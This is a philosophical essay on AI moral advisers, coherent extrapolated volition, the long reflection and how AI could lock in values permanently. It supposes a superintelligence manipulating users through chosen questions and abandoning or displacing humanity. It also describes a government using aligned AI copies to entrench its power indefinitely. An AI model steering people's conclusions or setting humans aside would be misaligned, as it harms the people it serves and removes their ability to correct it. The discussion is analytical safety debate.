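Several philosophers have designed AI advisers with these dangers in mind. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed an AI that would monitor the conditions in which a person makes moral decisions, alert her to her biases and advise her on what to do. It might notice, for example, that she was about to choose between job applicants after a sleepless night. They would tailor the AI to each user, and they argue that this would preserve the variety of moral views and make people more autonomous by helping them overcome their psychological limitations. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe an adviser that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent but takes account of the user's own principles.

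This protects the farmer from having others' values imposed on him. But it also brings back the first half of the dilemma, because an adviser that reasons from his principles will approve of cages if his principles permit them. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, Klincewicz (2016) thought Savulescu and Maslen's proposal was too weak to guide what users do. He preferred a machine that would use arguments from moral theories such as utilitarianism to persuade people who respond to reasons.

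Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggested an assistant modelled on Socrates, which Lara calls SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. It would question the user continually, so that he learned to check his facts, clarify his concepts and find faults in his own logic. It might ask the farmer what he means by a healthy hen and whether he would keep his dog in such a cage, then leave the decision to him. This would give him practice in moral reasoning. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out that people lose this practice if they leave moral deliberation entirely to machines.

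According to *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, the assistant would not be committed to any ethical view in advance. That may be too much to expect, since Volkman and Gabriels observe in *AI Moral Enhancement* that it would also assess whether the user's judgements were ethically plausible, which seems to require some moral content. The assistant could also influence the user through its choice of questions. With an ordinary chatbot this influence is fairly weak, but a superintelligence might know which ten questions would lead the farmer to any conclusion it chose. The Socratic method is a good way to teach someone to think, as long as the teacher isn't trying to control the result.

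### A sincerely moral machine

A superintelligence could harm people even if it had learned their moral principles and meant to follow them. Most people think it is acceptable to poison rats to protect a child from disease, and they may justify this by saying that the child understands more, has deeper relationships and can live a richer life. A superintelligence could apply the same principle to possible minds that are as far above ours as ours are above a rat's, and conclude that humanity should make way for them. Tests on ordinary moral questions might not reveal this moral extension risk, because the machine might answer them all as a kind person would.

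One possible safeguard is a rule that all minds above a certain level count equally. But a machine that tried to do as much good as possible might then create as many minds as it could just above that level. If a digital mind that met the standard needed only one watt, the 800 gigawatts that people consume as food could support 800 billion of them.

A better safeguard is the principle that those who already exist have claims that possible beings lack. Under this principle, nobody may kill a person to make room for a happier successor. However, it would not stop a superintelligence from neglecting that person, and it would protect them much less once the successors existed and needed the same land. People could instead insist that humanity keep a place in the future whatever else might be better, as a small nation insists on its own survival. They would have to admit that they were favoring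 their own kind, and they might also have to reconsider how they treat animals, since they would be rejecting the reason they usually give for it.

The philosopher Tim Mulgan raises a similar worry in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press). He argues that a superintelligence could reliably benefit people only if it knew first-hand what it is like to have goals and feel distress. Such a machine would be a rational agent. If Kant's followers are right, learning more about the world can change what a rational agent wants, and rational agents will end up with the same values. A superintelligence might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which people were irrelevant, and reluctantly set people aside. Pearce expected a machine that understood people's feelings to be kind, but on Mulgan's account it could still abandon them.

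Mulgan adds that trying to make a superintelligence friendly could leave people worse off than not trying. This is harder to accept, because it holds only if the Kantian view is true, the cosmic purpose has no place for people, and the machine built without that effort would have treated them better, which a paperclip maximiser would not. But he is right that even if there are true values, people can't assume those values would suit them.

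### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks how a much weaker mind could guide a much stronger one. A superintelligence would probably have options that no human could imagine, so he can't describe one. Instead, he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and writes seven short memoirs by those humans. In each, the ants have aligned the humans in a different way.

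| What the humans do for the ants | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die of one |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| The same tasks as before, though they may study anything in their free time | They identify a deadly fungus but don't fight it |
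| Only tell the ants what they have learned | They can report food and predators but can't explain infection |
| Only things the ants would recognise, based on any theory | They lead infected ants away but may not develop an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves anthills and the ants' surroundings unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
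| What the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues over what ants would think of travelling near the speed of light |

The last arrangement is the closest to value reform. The council can't ask the ants about space travel, and there may be no fact about what they would want, because an ant that understood the question would be a very different creature. The council might decide to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that decision would mostly reflect the council's own view of what is good for ants.

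The comparison exaggerates the human disadvantage in one way, because a person, unlike an ant, can know that she is missing something. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still say which side effects she would accept, and tell her doctor to do nothing until she has thought about it. Conitzer accepts that human understanding may keep growing through language and culture, but he doubts that it could reach everything. He cites quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have weaker systems in mind.

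His stories are therefore a weak objection to taking advice from an AI somewhat cleverer than people, but they make it doubtful that people's current goals could direct a mind as far above us as we are above ants. If moral realism were true, Conitzer would be more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, which would be more likely than people to discover what is right. But he asks whether we would accept its answer if that were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone who would refuse wants the future to be partly ours as well as good.

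### Guiding reform without fixing its result

Some proposals describe how people or machines should look for better values without saying what those values are. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, published in 2004. An AI would first work out what people want. It would then estimate what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. Finally, it would act on these estimated wishes where they agreed. For example, it might find that the farmer would oppose cages if he knew more about hens, and that nearly everyone else would too.

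The main objection is that the improved wishes may not agree. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start together and take a few steps will still be close to each other. But if each takes *n* independent steps of one metre in random directions, their typical distance apart is

√(2*n*) metres

That is about 4.5 metres after ten steps and 141 metres after ten thousand. Real reflection is less random than this, because facts and consistency pull people in the same direction. Yet people differ over which intuitions to trust, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to move from their present views. If moral realism is false, there may be no correct choice. Two people who want as much pleasure in the world as possible might still disagree about which experiences are best.

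Partial agreement may also be worth less than it seems. In a model by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. If nine factors equal one and the tenth equals 0.1, nine-tenths of the possible value is lost. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model can't represent a future with negative value. A society might treat every human well but run on the labour of suffering digital minds, and that one mistake could outweigh everything else.

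People might refuse to follow the wishes they would have after long reflection, even if they agreed with one another. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. After countless years of reflection, you might conclude that your partner's happiness matters no more than a stranger's and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would return the present even if they knew they would reach that conclusion.

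Extrapolated volition is one version of a more general idea, Bostrom's indirect normativity. Developers would accept that their own values might be wrong, so they would give the superintelligence a standard, such as "do what is morally right", and leave it to work out what the standard required and act accordingly. Bostrom argues that it would be much better at this than they are. In a passage Forethought quotes, he compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

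But somebody still has to choose the standard, and that choice depends on values. Developers who choose moral rightness risk the lizards. Those who choose people's improved wishes have to decide whether to count the wishes of children and hens. A mistake at this stage would affect everything that followed. Following the superintelligence's conclusions would also be moral deference on the largest possible scale, unless it had to explain them and people could veto them. Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may require solving every problem in philosophy, though he thinks people might manage reasonably well without that.

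A long reflection would leave more of the work to people. MacAskill describes the idea, which he and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). People would first make the world stable and safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life is and what kind of society would be best before making irreversible decisions. MacAskill now sees this as one form of a broader idea, viatopia, a society on track for a nearly ideal future even if nobody knows yet what that will be. Such a society would give better arguments a chance to win and keep many options open, much as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can by getting a good education first.

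The difficulty is that somebody has to stop impatient people from acting before the reflection is over. If one country began settling other star systems early, the rest might have to follow or lose their share. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power might decide which arguments people could hear, and it might not give up its position when the reflection ended.

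Groups with different values could also trade. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a few want the greatest possible total of well-being. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade requires much less agreement than extrapolated volition does. But it would do little for those with nothing to trade, such as hens, unless one of the groups cared about them.

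### How values could become permanent

People have often corrected bad values, but only because those values had not become permanent. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values is so entrenched that nobody can correct it. Until now, values have been able to change when rulers died and their successors disagreed with them. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence could instead preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

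Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how this might work. A dominant government writes a constitution, aligns an AI with it and gives that AI control of the police and the army. The government stores copies of the AI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. From time to time it starts up an original copy to check whether the AIs in daily use still have their original goals, much as if Americans could ask James Madison what he meant in the Constitution.

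A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first of these periods and halves in each later one. The chance that it never loses power is

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 81%

If the risk stayed at 10% every decade, its chance of lasting 500 years would be only about 0.5%.

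The values that become permanent might be those of very few people. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers thought even a world dictator might reflect, discover what was truly good and do it, but he would first have to want to know what was good. Politicians now mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. A dictator could use a superintelligent adviser in the same way, and would never have to answer anyone who disagreed.

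Good intentions could lead to lock-in too. People who had just reformed their values would have a strong motive to protect them, though the merchants in the slave port would also have thought their values worth preserving. Leaving the question open might seem reckless to anyone who feared that fascists would win later. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences, and those of their children. Some might make themselves incapable of doubt to prove their loyalty to a cause. If moral progress depends partly on children who see things differently from their parents, it could stop.

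A society's beliefs could narrow even if nobody planned it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a loop in which AI learns opinions from people, repeats them to people and then learns from the result. Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person collects evidence and also gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂, while the AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. People don't realise that the AI's estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. They become too confident, the AI learns their confidence, and the loop repeats. The estimates settle on the truth if

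(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold they don't, and in numerical tests the group became more and more certain of something false. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough.

An AI with a billion users may not pass the threshold easily, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less, as Qiu and colleagues note. Suppose the AI merely averages its users' views, so that λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1). The left side of the formula is then just λ₂, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. That would be odd with a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes, but it might be normal with a superintelligence.

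The other evidence in the paper is weaker. In a simulation, 100 agents run by a small language model repeatedly consulted an authority that got its opinions from them. Their views converged near one extreme on all four topics tested. Language models may be more easily led than people, so the simulation only shows what could happen.

Qiu and colleagues also examined a year of real ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users. In messages about morality, politics and religion, the variety of ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates studied, though other measures gave less consistent results. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and aren't sure what caused the drops. What people type to a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to their values, since they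 may start using it for different things without changing their minds.

A superintelligence could break such a loop in factual matters by making its own measurements. It is less clear what it could measure to tell whether a whole society had come to value the wrong things. People who still disagreed might be the only ones to notice, so it would be dangerous for everyone to rely on the same adviser. Communities could use advisers from different makers, trained on different sources, and some could use none. If one community's values went badly wrong, people in others would still be independent enough to object.
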